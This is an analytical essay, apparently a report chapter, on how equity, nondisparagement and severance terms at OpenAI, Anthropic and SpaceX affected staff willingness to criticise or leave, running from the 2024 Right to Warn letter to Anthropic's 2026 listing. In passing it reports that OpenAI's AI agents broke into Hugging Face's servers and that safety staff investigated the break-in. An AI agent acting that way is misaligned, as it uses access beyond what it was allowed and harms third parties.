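On 4 June, between the memo and the new sale policy, thirteen current and former employees of AI companies published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar and colleagues argued that employees are among the few people who can hold AI companies to account while governments do not oversee them effectively. They wrote that confidentiality agreements stopped them from raising concerns with anyone except the companies that might be at fault. They added that ordinary whistleblower laws offered little help because those laws focus on illegal conduct, and many of the risks that worried the signatories were not yet regulated.

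They asked AI companies to accept four principles:

1. No agreement may forbid criticism of the company over risks, and the company may not retaliate by "hindering any vested economic benefit".
2. Staff and former staff can raise concerns anonymously, by a verifiable process, with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation.
3. The company supports open criticism and lets people raise such concerns in public too, as long as they protect trade secrets.
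4. The company does not retaliate against people who publicly share confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

OpenAI's May concessions already went beyond the first half of the first principle, because they freed people to criticise the company about anything, not only risks. The second half covered more than the memo did. "Hindering" a benefit includes keeping someone out of a tender offer, and OpenAI had so far stated only an expectation about that, not a promise. The fourth principle went much further than any concession the company had made. It would have let an employee publish confidential material, in some circumstances, without losing their job or facing a lawsuit. The signatories accepted that people should first use a proper anonymous process once one existed.

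Eleven of the letter's thirteen signatories were current or former OpenAI employees. The five who signed by name, including Hilton and Kokotajlo, had all left the company. The four who still worked there signed anonymously. Two former employees also signed anonymously, although the memo had promised twelve days earlier that their units were safe. Those two may have had mutual nondisparagement agreements, doubted the promise or worried about future employers. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind was the only person to sign by name while working at a leading AI company. The AI researchers Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter.

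An OpenAI spokeswoman replied that the company was proud of its safety record and agreed that "rigorous debate is crucial". Casey Newton, in Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?*, sympathised with the signatories but thought they had told readers very little. He counted one specific complaint in the accompanying New York Times article, in which Kokotajlo said some employees believed Microsoft had released a version of GPT-4 in its Bing search engine without proper testing. Microsoft denied this, but by August Senator Warren's office (2024) had published a letter noting that Microsoft had reversed itself about a test in India that OpenAI's safety board had not yet approved.

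The signatories probably gave few details because, as Newton also mentioned, they were still bound by the confidentiality promises they had made when they joined, which the May release left in force.

### Questions from Congress

In July, whistleblowers complained to the US Securities and Exchange Commission that OpenAI's agreements were illegal, and on 22 July five senators wrote to Altman. In the letter, published by Senator Schatz's office (2024), they asked whether OpenAI would give up any other provision that could penalise critics, "such as the ability to prevent employees from selling their equity" in tender offers, and if not, why not.

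Kwon did not answer that question in his reply of 31 July. He repeated that OpenAI had never cancelled vested equity and would not do so whatever people had signed, and added that the company had updated its documents to match. Excluding a critic from a sale would have been very damaging after Altman's "full stop", and OpenAI may well have had no intention of doing it. That makes the omission harder to understand, because the company would have given up almost nothing by promising not to. As long as it left the point open, a cautious former employee had some reason to stay quiet before the next sale.

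Chuck Grassley, a Republican senator from Iowa, also sought OpenAI's employment agreements and wrote to Altman on 1 August. His staff had asked OpenAI twice in July for its past and current agreements and had not received them, a spokesperson told The Washington Post.

A week later Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Lori Trahan, both Massachusetts Democrats, sent a longer list of questions. They asked for the notices OpenAI had sent to staff in May and July, the documents it had updated in July, and every version of its employee handbook since January 2022. OpenAI had set up an anonymous hotline, the Integrity Line, that spring, and they also asked how many reports it had received, how many had reached the board, and whether the company had disciplined anyone who used it.

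Their most useful question was which document would prevail if the handbook conflicted with an employee's severance, nondisparagement or nondisclosure agreement. OpenAI had told the five senators that its handbook protected people who reported concerns to government agencies, but that protection would mean little if a signed contract overrode it. Warren and Trahan set a deadline of 22 August, but no answer from OpenAI has become public. Kwon's letter to the five senators is the closest thing to one, and it predates Warren and Trahan's questions. The claim that OpenAI rewrote its contracts in 2024 therefore rests on the company's own word.

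### Who could sell afterwards

The sale to SoftBank in December 2024 was the first real test of the June policy. Goldman (2024), in *Hundreds of OpenAI's current and ex-employees*, reported that current and former employees could each sell up to $10 million in stock. The only eligibility condition she described was the age of the stock, and she did not mention exit papers or criticism. Competitors' staff apparently qualified too, as Goldman noted that Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and Jack Clark, who left OpenAI in 2021 and helped found its rival Anthropic, seemed to meet the criteria.

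Every eligible current employee could sell the full $10 million, but OpenAI still guaranteed former employees only $2 million. Anything above that depended on how many people sold. Holders had about $2 billion of eligible stock and SoftBank had agreed to buy $1.6 billion, so up to $400 million might have gone unsold, and former employees would have had their sales cut first. In the worst case, a former employee with $10 million of stock could have sold only $2 million, the same as under the previous rules.

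OpenAI had announced that priority in June, so it did not break its word. The rule also has an ordinary business justification, since a company gains more from keeping current staff content than from paying former staff. It still gave staff a modest reason to stay until the next sale. Former employees remained part of later sales. *OpenAI staffers to sell $6 billion in stock to SoftBank, other investors* (Clark, 2025) lists them among the sellers.

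Donations took much longer to settle. The June policy left open whether former staff could give equity to charity, and Field (2025), in *OpenAI is finally letting employees donate their equity to charity*, found that OpenAI had held no donation round since 2022. OpenAI told staff to expect one soon after the SoftBank sale, then put it on hold indefinitely. In November 2025 it opened a round to current and former employees, about 18 months late by the estimate of one person familiar with the matter. OpenAI strongly recommended that they consult a tax or financial adviser, but gave them less time to decide than the 20 business days that American rules require for a tender offer. Field's source thought the short deadline would make it hard for some people to take part.

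Just before this round, OpenAI had replaced its staff's claims on future profits with a stake in a more conventional company. Its chair announced on 28 October 2025, in *Built to benefit everyone* (Taylor, 2025), that the recapitalisation was complete and the nonprofit was still in control. The nonprofit received 26% of the for-profit company and Microsoft roughly 27%, while investors and employees held 47%, according to the news report *OpenAI completes its for-profit recapitalization*. Field's source put the value of a share at about $483, up from about $430 in that month's tender offer, and attributed part of the rise to a reduction in the future profits that OpenAI owed its nonprofit.

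The restructuring also made the wording of the 2024 promises matter more. OpenAI had told former staff that it would not cancel "vested units", which, read literally, does not cover shares. Altman's phrase, "vested equity", does cover them, but he used it in a social media post. It would be embarrassing for OpenAI to argue that the switch from units to shares had released it from its promise, and there is no sign that it has tried. In a dispute, however, staff can rely mainly on the terms of their new shares.

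### Who spoke afterwards

After the release, former employees criticised OpenAI more openly, some of them in court. In April 2025, twelve of them asked to file a brief in Elon Musk's case against the company (Goldman, 2025, *12 former OpenAI employees asked to be heard in Elon Musk's lawsuit*). Lawrence Lessig, a Harvard law professor, submitted the request for them. They accused OpenAI of betraying the nonprofit mission that had drawn them to it, and one called Altman a "person of low integrity". According to The Decoder, the former researcher Todor Markov alleged that Altman had misled employees, and cited the confidentiality agreements. The court rejected the brief because it contained factual assertions and did not help with the legal questions.

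Former employees also signed *Not for Private Gain* (2025), an open letter that month asking the attorneys general of California and Delaware to oppose the restructuring and, Fortune reported, to make sure the nonprofit kept control. After more than a year of negotiation with both offices, OpenAI's final structure did keep the nonprofit in control, at least formally. Outsiders cannot tell how much the former employees contributed to that outcome.

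Under the old terms, a signer who called the chief executive dishonest in a court filing would clearly have risked their units. The release therefore probably made some of this criticism possible, but the size of its effect is uncertain. The planned restructuring gave former staff something new and specific to object to, and some of the twelve may never have signed a nondisparagement agreement or may already have sold their equity. Twelve is also few compared with the hundreds who had left, though many of those presumably had no complaint.

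Field reported that during 2025 OpenAI employees increasingly complained in chat threads and all-staff meetings that they could not donate their equity. OpenAI also put its protections for internal critics in writing, in an October 2024 policy that banned retaliation against people who raised concerns in good faith and allowed them to report to government agencies (OpenAI, 2024). The version adopted in January 2026 added a separate route for AI safety concerns, which can reach a committee of the board, and stated that staff need not warn the company before going to an outside authority (OpenAI, 2026).

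The newer policy partly meets the four principles of 2024 on anonymous reporting and disclosure to regulators, but not on disclosure to the public. It lists media leaks among the misconduct that staff should report. When OpenAI announced the policy, it confirmed that confidentiality agreements still prohibit current and former employees from revealing trade secrets, except in legally protected disclosures.

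The policy also protects employees, agents, interns and others providing services to the company, but not former employees. Its examples of retaliation are dismissal, demotion, harassment and isolation, none of which can easily happen to someone who has left. An appendix for the European Union extends the protection to former employees and shareholders where local law requires it. A former employee in San Francisco who fears being excluded from a share sale has to rely on the promises OpenAI made in 2024.

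## Staff with large stakes: OpenAI in November 2023 and in 2025–2026

The promises of 2024 mattered most to people who had left OpenAI or were about to. Current staff hold equity too, and it can influence them without any special clause. A large stake might make them loyal to the leader if they credit him with its value or fear he could take it away. It might instead make them care only about the company's value, in which case they should turn against a leader who threatens it. Or it might have little effect on how they treat either one. Several events at OpenAI since 2023 offer evidence about which is closest to the truth.

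### The letter of November 2023

On Friday 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, stating that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. The board also removed its chair, Greg Brockman, a co-founder and the company's president, who resigned hours later. Three senior researchers then resigned too. According to The Information, a sale of employee shares was in its final stages at the time. Thrive Capital, an investment firm, was leading the sale at a valuation of about $86 billion, and a person familiar with it expected it to close as soon as the following month.

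By Saturday, three former employees who had planned to sell no longer expected the sale to happen, or expected a lower price if it did. That night the sale looked safe again, because staff were working to bring Altman and Brockman back. On Sunday night, the board appointed Emmett Shear, a co-founder of Twitch, as interim chief executive. Soon after midnight in California, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, announced that Altman, Brockman and other staff would join Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor. According to the timed headlines on The Information's *OpenAI's PR Challenge*, the first report of a staff letter came about six and a half hours later.

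The signatories wrote that they "may choose to resign" and join Microsoft, which had assured them of jobs, unless every director resigned and the company reinstated Altman and Brockman. About 700 of roughly 770 employees signed within a day or so, and 747 (97%) eventually did. Sutskever signed, although he had sat on the board that dismissed Altman three days earlier. Altman returned as chief executive on the night of 21 November, and three of the four directors who had removed him left the board.

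### The case that money moved them

Staff had a lot to lose. The Thrive sale would have valued OpenAI at $86 billion, about three times the valuation at which investors had bought employees' units earlier in 2023. Units worth $2 million in the Thrive sale would have been worth about $670,000 at the earlier valuation. If the sale failed, employees counting on that money might have had to wait another year for a chance to sell.

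Money also explains why staff preferred bringing Altman back to following him to Microsoft. Microsoft offered to match their pay, but it was unclear whether that covered the OpenAI units they already owned, which would have lost most of their value if nearly everyone left. Employees who spoke to Business Insider that December said few of them wanted to work for Microsoft, and one described the threat to leave as something of a bluff. A mass resignation was the worst financial outcome for anyone with valuable units, so threatening one made financial sense only if the board was likely to give way first.

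The same employees described pressure to sign. Long-serving staff, who had the most equity, drafted the letter and phoned colleagues late on Sunday night to ask them to sign. Once nine in ten had signed, anyone who had not was conspicuous and would have to work for Altman if he came back. Helen Toner, one of the directors who had voted to dismiss him, gave a similar explanation in a podcast interview in May 2024. She said staff had heard that the only alternatives were Altman's return and the destruction of the company, and that some expected a large payment from the share sale while others were afraid of crossing him. Toner had an interest in explanations that did not reflect badly on her decision, but research on coups as coordination problems describes a similar dynamic, in which people join whichever side they expect to win.

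The share sale cannot have been everyone's motive. OpenAI had only about 375 employees in January 2023, so around half of the people who could sign had joined within the year. These recent recruits had few vested units, and they could not have sold any if OpenAI already applied the two-year rule it used in the later SoftBank sale. Yet even if all 23 employees who did not sign were recent recruits, about 94% of recent recruits signed, close to the rate among longer-serving employees with millions to sell.

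That weakens the sale as an explanation more than it weakens money in general. A recent recruit's unvested grant also depended on the valuation, and recent recruits were probably the most exposed to pressure because they had the least standing in the company.

### Other reasons to sign

The board gave staff no example of Altman's lack of candour, so they had to judge the dismissal of a successful chief executive on a single sentence. Even employees without equity could reasonably have objected to that. Shear seems to have understood the problem, because he promised to hire an independent investigator within 30 days to find out why the board had acted. Fortune (2023) doubted that this would do much to calm the staff, who had lost trust in the directors. The reconstituted board later commissioned a review from the law firm WilmerHale, which reported in March 2024 that the dismissal resulted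 from a breakdown in trust rather than concern about product safety or the company's finances. Staff who backed Altman were therefore not ignoring a specific danger that the board had told them about.

Some people who opposed the board had no lasting loyalty to Altman. Leike publicly called for the directors to resign, but six months later he left the company, complaining that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Sutskever left the same week. Both still owned OpenAI equity, so whatever tied them to Altman in November was gone by May despite their financial stake.

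Others clearly did feel loyal. During the weekend, dozens of employees posted "OpenAI is nothing without its people" on social media, and Altman answered many of them with a heart. These posts are weak evidence of loyalty, because someone who only wanted to look loyal would have posted the same thing.

Visa holders are a better test of whether equity explains the signatures. Some signatories were in the United States on work visas sponsored by OpenAI. A person on the most common such visa, the H-1B, generally has at most 60 days after leaving a job to find a new sponsor or leave the country. Microsoft could have sponsored them, but nobody knew how quickly it could process hundreds of people at once. Equity alone is a poor explanation for accepting that risk. But signing endangered a person's visa only if the staff carried out their threat to resign, which became less likely with each signature.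 Visa holders who refused to sign would also have faced the same pressure as everyone else.

A small piece of evidence suggests that opinions about the company also mattered. A 2023 paper on interpretability, the study of how neural networks work internally, had nine authors who were still at OpenAI. Only five of them had signed when about 90% of all staff had. The nine presumably held equity on much the same terms as their colleagues. Nine people are too few to support much of a conclusion, and some of the other four may have signed later.

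The deeper difficulty is that Altman's return and the recovery of the valuation were practically inseparable that weekend. Employees would have signed whether they were devoted to Altman, cared only about the price of their units, or thought the board incompetent. OpenAI completed the share sale by March 2024, so those who signed for the money received it.

The episode shows more about power than about motives. The directors had full legal authority to dismiss the chief executive, but the staff reversed their decision in five days. Because the board also depended on the staff, their refusal to accept the dismissal protected the chief executive from the body responsible for holding him to account, whereas Davidson and his co-authors see staff as a check on leaders.

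### Cash in hand

Two years later, many of the same people turned their stock into cash. In October 2025, more than 600 current and former employees sold about $6.6 billion of stock to investors, roughly $11 million each on average. About 75 of them sold the maximum of $30 million each, for a total of about $2.25 billion, or a third of the sale. The others averaged around $8 million each. If OpenAI kept its two-year rule, every seller had received stock by October 2023, a month before the letter, so the sellers were largely people who worked at OpenAI when the board fired Altman or who had left before then.

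The sale valued OpenAI at $500 billion, more than three times its $157 billion valuation in late 2024. The price of employees' shares only doubled, from the $210 SoftBank paid to about $430. OpenAI had issued a great deal of new stock to investors in between, which probably accounts for most of the difference. The share price matters more than the valuation to an employee deciding whether to stay.

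In August 2026, OpenAI was reportedly buying about $7 billion more stock from its staff, this time with its own money. Secondary reports give different valuations for that purchase, so the dollar total is the better guide to what staff received. In earlier rounds, an outside investor bought the stock and had a say in the terms. A company that buys the stock itself controls who may sell and whether there is money to pay them. But OpenAI was also preparing for a stock market listing, and staff would no longer need its permission to sell once any lock-up period after the listing had ended.

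Selling stock should make it easier for employees to leave or speak out. The log-utility assumption used earlier for the clawback threat, under which every halving of wealth hurts equally, gives a rough idea of how much easier. Suppose an employee has $500,000 in savings and would forfeit $3 million of unvested stock by resigning, and ignore for now any vested stock they cannot sell. Staying would eventually leave them with $3.5 million, seven times their savings, so resigning would hurt as much as almost three halvings of their wealth. If they had also sold stock and kept $5 million after tax, resigning would still forfeit $3 million, but it would reduce their wealth from $8.5 million to $5.5 million, which is less than one halving. The company would then have to offer $33 million in unvested stock to give them as strong a financial reason to stay as before.

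The calculation exaggerates the change, because vested stock has value even before its owner can sell it. It also leaves out how the value of new stock might change. Someone who received a grant at $210 a share and saw the price reach $430 had more reason to stay than on the day of the grant, without any decision by the company. Not all large holders sell all their stock, either. The 75 people who reached the cap presumably had more to sell, and they still needed OpenAI's permission to sell it.

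Competition for recruits pushes companies to loosen equity's hold on staff. In December 2025, OpenAI dropped its requirement that new staff work for six months before any of their equity vested, so a disappointed recruit could leave almost immediately with some equity. Unvested stock still gives longer-serving staff whose grants have grown a reason to stay.

There is little evidence on who left. In February 2026, four months after the October sale, at least four prominent people left OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI within a week or so, some of them very publicly. Tech Brew's *One exit after another* (2026) mentions a New York Times op-ed by one of them and a two-page letter by Mrinank Sharma, a safety researcher at Anthropic, and attributes the departures mainly to ethical concerns. The timing is consistent with cash having freed people at OpenAI to leave, but the other two companies had not held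 that sale, and it is not known which of the people leaving OpenAI had taken part in it.

The senior departures of summer 2026 are even less useful as evidence. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) reported that Altman's top deputy, a longtime chief operating officer and the chief revenue officer were among those who left within a month, around the time of the $7 billion purchase. Axios attributed the changes more to the company's strategy than to the general competition for AI talent. Denise Dresser, the chief revenue officer, had been there for less than a year, too short for much of a grant to vest.

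A July 2026 letter signed by more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies is better evidence about whether staff speak out. The signatories called for a way to slow the development of the most advanced AI so that safety work could catch up, according to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). A slowdown would probably reduce the value of their own stock, or at least delay its growth. Two years earlier, the Right to Warn letter had thirteen signatories, and all four who still worked at OpenAI withheld their names.

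Cash is unlikely to be the main reason for the difference. OpenAI's agents had just broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and each person who signs with a thousand others runs far less risk than someone who signs alone. The letter shows that large holdings did not stop employees from asking for something that could cost them money.

### Brockman's donations

In 2026, OpenAI's staff disagreed with Brockman, one of the company's leaders, over Leading the Future, a super PAC. Unlike in 2023, what the leader wanted conflicted with what was good for the company's reputation. Brockman and his wife had promised the group $50 million, according to the group. Super PACs are American political committees that can raise and spend unlimited amounts on elections but cannot give money to candidates. Leading the Future was campaigning for candidates who favoured the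 AI industry and against supporters of stricter regulation. One of its targets, the New York state legislator Alex Bores, lost his primary for a seat in Congress.

Staff objected, and OpenAI's leaders began to respond in June. *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* (Lovely, 2026), which draws on internal Slack messages, reports that on 1 June Kwon showed employees a preview of a blog post on the company's approach to politics. That month the company stated that Brockman had donated to the super PAC in a personal capacity. Brockman then wrote on Slack that he felt "terrible" that the group kept reflecting on the company and had become such a distraction for staff. He added that he and his wife had given $25 million and had "no plans to donate more at this time". The New York Times reported his decision on 30 September, according to *OpenAI President Reportedly Pulls Support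 From Controversial AI Super PAC* (Yildirim, 2026).

By July, several OpenAI employees had also given more than $200,000 of their own money in total to a super PAC set up to counter Leading the Future. Pho and Waldron (2026), in *OpenAI workers ditched their boss' politics for Anthropic's*, concluded that these donors had aligned themselves with OpenAI's main competitor. Their gifts came to less than 1% of what Brockman and his wife had already given, and his message suggests that he cared more about the trouble the donations caused inside the company than about their size.

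Brockman was also under pressure from outside, since public opinion was turning against AI and data centres and Leading the Future was attracting hostile press coverage. But the timing suggests that staff influenced him, because about a hundred Democratic campaign workers urged their party to refuse the group's money only in September, some three months after his message. Staff did not get everything they might have wanted, since the group kept the first $25 million and had other rich backers, including the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. Brockman kept his standing at OpenAI despite the dispute. In August, Axios described him as getting more involved at every level of the company and building its new leadership team.

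The dispute counts against the idea that equity makes staff loyal to leaders. In 2023 the signatories demanded the reinstatement of both Altman and Brockman, but less than three years later employees with far more valuable stock publicly opposed Brockman. They were not all the same people, because OpenAI had hired many staff in the meantime. Their opposition is partly consistent with wanting to protect the value of their shares, since a president whose politics made the company unpopular was a liability before a stock market listing. The donations to the rival group fit that explanation less well, because the donors were supporting candidates who wanted tighter rules for their own employer.

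Opposing Brockman in this way was also fairly safe. Many employees did it together, the subject did not involve confidential information, and there are no reports that anyone lost a job or equity over it.

### Three dismissals

On 1 October 2026, the day after the Times report about Brockman, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI had let METR and another safety group, Redwood Research, examine its internal records for six days, and Korbak was METR's technical contact.

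OpenAI first stated that the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" and that it had found a pattern of misconduct (CBS News, *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*, 2026). On 8 October the three published a four-page letter, and each gave a separate account on social media (Forlini, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, 2026; NPR).

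| Researcher | Reason OpenAI gave, by their account | Their reply |
|---|---|---|
| Korbak | The way he communicated with METR | Talking to METR was his job |
| Balesni | Speaking too much to outside safety organisations | He never shared the company's intellectual property |
| Wang | Opening an executive's email | She had access for recruiting, and IT had not acted on her request to remove it |

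Korbak added that OpenAI had told him this only verbally and had not specified what he was supposed to have said or when. The letter also denied that the three had leaked concerns about OpenAI's Astra model to The Information, which published an article on the subject on 1 September. Balesni's work included cooperation between companies on keeping AI systems open to monitoring, and according to the letter he removed sensitive details from material before sharing it.

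OpenAI responded on 9 October that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). The company told NPR that the three had broken its policies more than once and that the violations went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group. It also released an internal memo in which a research leader "strongly" agreed with the researchers' recommendations, including that OpenAI keep working with outside evaluators.

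These accounts are partly compatible. Korbak and Balesni say OpenAI dismissed them over their contact with outside groups, and OpenAI says it dismissed them for mishandling information, which could have happened during that contact. *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that some of the information concerned the architecture of OpenAI's infrastructure, which a company would have good reason to protect even from a trusted evaluator. The two sides disagree about whether the rule-breaking was the reason for the dismissals or a pretext. Evidence about how OpenAI treated other employees who broke the same rules would help settle this, but none is public.

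Some details favour the company. The complaint against Wang differed in kind from the others, and she accepts that she still had access to the inbox. But dismissing three safety staff at the same time, without written reasons, is also consistent with a pretext. OpenAI may have a legitimate reason for saying so little, since describing the information would reveal some of it, but its silence leaves other employees unable to tell what they must avoid. Neither side had changed its position when EconoTimes' *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Amid Dispute Over Outside Audits* (2026) covered the story again on 23 October.

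Whistleblower law probably does not help the researchers, because California protects disclosures made to the government or within a company, but apparently not those made to private groups. Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, called the dismissals outrageous and promised to demand answers from OpenAI.

The three wrote that their dismissal had made former colleagues "afraid to speak". In the inequality for silence, the dismissals raised p, how likely an employee thinks it is that the company will act against them. An employee who sees colleagues lose their jobs over contact with an approved evaluator, without learning which messages broke the rules, may stop talking to evaluators. The risk of losing their job and unvested equity is enough to cause this without a nondisparagement clause, and a larger grant gives them more reason to be cautious.

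### The researchers' equity

Neither OpenAI nor the researchers have said publicly what happened to the researchers' equity, or whether the company offered them severance or an exit agreement. Their unvested equity would normally have lapsed on the day they left. It is not known how much vested or unvested equity they had, or whether any of them sold stock in 2025 or 2026.

Under OpenAI's old terms, these three could also have lost their vested equity, because the company could cancel the units of people it dismissed, and it accused them of something very close to a breach of confidentiality. Altman's 2024 promise about vested equity made no exception for dismissed staff, so their vested shares should be safe if the company applies the promise to shares as well as to the old units.

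Their conduct suggests that they did not feel bound to silence. Within about a week of the first report, Balesni publicly called his dismissal pretextual, and Wang warned colleagues that they could be next. Someone who had accepted money for a nondisparagement promise would be very unlikely to write that. OpenAI may have offered them such an agreement and they refused it, or it may have offered them nothing.

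There is no report that OpenAI dropped its old condition that people selling shares comply with company policies, and it has now determined that these three broke those policies. If the condition survives in the documents for its newer shares, OpenAI could bar the three from future sales without cancelling any vested shares they still hold, at least until it lists on a stock exchange.

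## Exit terms at Anthropic, SpaceX and xAI

OpenAI's rivals also had ways to keep departing staff quiet. Anthropic offered some of them new money for a nondisparagement promise. SpaceX, which took over Elon Musk's AI company xAI in February 2026, kept the power to take back shares its staff had already earned. Both companies listed on the stock market in 2026, and a listing removes much of an employer's power over its staff's shares.

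### Anthropic's severance agreements

In mid-2024, soon after OpenAI's reversal, Oliver Habryka, who runs a nonprofit that hosts online discussion of AI risk, wrote that Anthropic had asked at least some employees to sign nondisparagement agreements and keep them secret. He based this on private information he could not share. He knew of no case in which Anthropic had withheld vested equity, but he thought the effect on public debate was similarly bad.

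Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, replied publicly that the company had never tied nondisparagement agreements to vested equity. He said it had included nondisparagement terms by default in its severance agreements, and in some employment contracts outside the United States. Anthropic had concluded that this routine use conflicted with its mission, he said, and had been removing the terms from its standard agreements since 1 June. He added that anyone who had signed was free to say so, and that he regretted that some earlier agreements were "unclear on this point".

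Habryka rejected the word "unclear", answering that the agreements he knew of plainly forbade signers to mention the nondisparagement clause. A former employee who had left in mid-2022 confirmed this, calling their own agreement "very explicit", but thought McCandlish might not have known about it. McCandlish then indirectly conceded Habryka's point, writing that Anthropic was not claiming it had "never offered a confidential non-disparagement agreement", only that everyone was now free to talk about having signed one.

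The number of people who signed is not public. Companies usually offer severance to people they dismiss or lay off, not to everyone who resigns, and one employee who left in 2023 said he was not offered it. An employee still at Anthropic reread their employment contract and found no nondisparagement clause. This is weak evidence, because OpenAI's staff would not have found the clause in their hiring paperwork either.

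### Paying for silence and threatening for it

Severance usually gives people a much weaker reason to sign than a threat to vested equity does. The employee in the earlier example had $350,000 in savings and $2 million in vested equity. If OpenAI had carried out its threat, refusing to sign would have cut their wealth from $2.35 million to $350,000, which is like halving it almost three times. Accepting $100,000 in severance would have raised it to $2.45 million, about 6% of a doubling. Under logarithmic utility, the threat gives this person roughly 45 times as strong a reason to sign as the severance does.

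If the company dismisses someone with $100,000 in savings before any equity vests, however, the same severance doubles their wealth. Severance therefore buys silence most easily from recent recruits and people with little saved, while a threat to vested equity puts the most pressure on long-serving staff, who usually know more.

Anthropic's terms were also common. Another participant in the discussion, a startup founder, had received severance templates from an investor and a law firm, and both contained nondisparagement and confidentiality clauses. The founder argued that companies have ordinary reasons for such clauses. They often cannot explain publicly why they dismissed someone, so they cannot answer that person's public account, and they do not want every later departing employee to demand the same payment.

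Habryka's argument does not depend on how unfair the bargain was to the employee. If a former Anthropic researcher never criticises the company, the public loses the same information whether the researcher signed to keep a fortune or to get three months' pay. But the total effect of severance offers may have been smaller, because they reach fewer people and are easier to refuse.

The secrecy did damage more comparable to that at OpenAI, because outsiders had reason to discount favourable remarks from any former employee, including those who had never received an offer. One critic in the discussion pointed out that Anthropic could have ended that doubt in May, when OpenAI's terms became public. The company began changing its documents two weeks later but told the public only after Habryka had raised the matter.

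### What stayed in force at Anthropic

McCandlish promised that Anthropic would not enforce a nondisparagement agreement against anyone who wanted to raise safety concerns. Others immediately asked whether the agreements still banned all other criticism, such as complaints about pay or the company's treatment of customers. His next reply did not settle this. He added that Anthropic would "continue to honor" its own nondisparagement and nondisclosure obligations, for example those in mutual agreements, and invited signers with concerns to email human resources. The person who left in 2022 later reported that Anthropic had released them from their entire agreement.

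On paper, Anthropic's concession was narrower than OpenAI's release of most former staff from their nondisparagement agreements in May. Anthropic let people disclose that they had signed such agreements and made an exception for safety concerns. That exception covers a lot at an AI developer, but its limits are unclear. A former employee who thought Anthropic had broken a promise about its governance would have had to guess whether that counted as a safety concern, or ask the company.

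McCandlish also pointed to an anonymous channel for reporting breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic's rules on what safeguards its more capable models need. An employee explained that reports go through an outside platform, which people can still use after they leave. By default, reports went to the Responsible Scaling Officer, who was then McCandlish. Anyone who distrusted him could escalate to the board, where Daniela Amodei, the company's president, handled the reports. Concerns about the chief executive, Dario Amodei, would therefore have gone to his sister if escalated. The employee agreed to suggest adding another board member as an option.

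### Anthropic's staff after the listing

Anthropic closed its initial public offering on 20 November 2026, after selling 1.127 billion shares at $83 each (Anthropic, 2026). Its roughly 5,300 employees reportedly held equity worth $232 billion in total (Compton, 2026, *Anthropic IPO turns thousands of tech workers into overnight millionaires, reports say*). That averages about $44 million each, roughly 25 times what Kokotajlo stood to lose at OpenAI, though early employees probably hold far more than recent recruits.

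Anthropic's amended filing of 10 November let staff sell shares from the first day of trading, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Outlines Early Resale Dates as Selby Warns on AI Market* (2026). Current and former employees, consultants, and directors and officers other than the founders could together sell up to 316 million shares, worth about $26 billion at the offering price, with a cap of 10% of the group's restricted shares. More restricted shares could become eligible 27, 48, 62 and 76 days after the date of the prospectus, the last of which falls in early February 2027. Dina (2026), in *‘An important barometer for investors’ AI appetite’*, also reported that staff could sell 10% of their shares on the first day.

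The filing put current and former employees in one group, whereas OpenAI had once let former staff sell only a fifth as much as current staff. The filing also set the release dates in advance, which leaves managers little room to favour one person over another.

Anthropic's employees also received a formal vote. The cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a special class of stock for employees other than the co-founders, which has no economic value but carries a vote on "certain limited matters". A company of the seven co-founders holds 50.1% of the vote on most shareholder questions. The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects a majority of the board, and its trustees are meant to have no financial interest in the company. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, interprets the structure as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the trust.

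If that reading is right, Anthropic's charter provides for something like what happened at OpenAI in November 2023, when staff sided with the chief executive and defeated the directors. The trust can check the founders only as long as employees are willing to support it against them. Employees own tens of millions of dollars of stock each, on average, and a dispute over slowing the company down for safety would put that wealth at risk. But they could also side with the trust, and their votes would then stop the founders from overruling it.

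### SpaceX's hold on vested shares

SpaceX used harsher terms. In 2024, TechCrunch saw internal documents that let the company buy back vested shares within six months of an employee leaving for any reason, and pay $0 a share if it had dismissed the employee for cause. SpaceX could also bar current and former staff from its share sales if they had committed "an act of dishonesty against the company" or broken a written company policy.

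SpaceX normally held two buy-backs a year, which were employees' main chance to sell their shares. A ban from them could last indefinitely, because the company had no plans to go public at the time. One former employee told TechCrunch that a ban "effectively zeros out your shares, at least for a long time", even for people who had paid thousands of dollars in tax on them. For example, an employee who paid $70,000 in tax when shares worth $200,000 vested, and was then barred from selling, would be $70,000 poorer in cash and hold shares they could not sell. OpenAI's units did not create this problem when they were granted, because their declared value was zero.

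The terms did not mention criticism, but they could still cover it. Talking to a journalist without permission breaches the written policies of most companies, and an employer that decides what "dishonesty" means can apply the word broadly. One former employee said employees often did not know about that condition when they signed up on the platform that managed their equity. Another said the terms "keep everyone under their control, even if they have left the company". These accounts are few and anonymous, and people who feel wronged are more likely to talk to a reporter. Still, they describe a fear of losing shares, which the terms would cause in anyone who took them seriously.

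Mary Russell, a lawyer who specialises in stock options, told TechCrunch that share sales do not usually include a condition about cause. She also thought it unusual for a traditional startup to keep the right to buy back vested shares from people who had done nothing wrong. SpaceX did not respond to TechCrunch's requests for comment.

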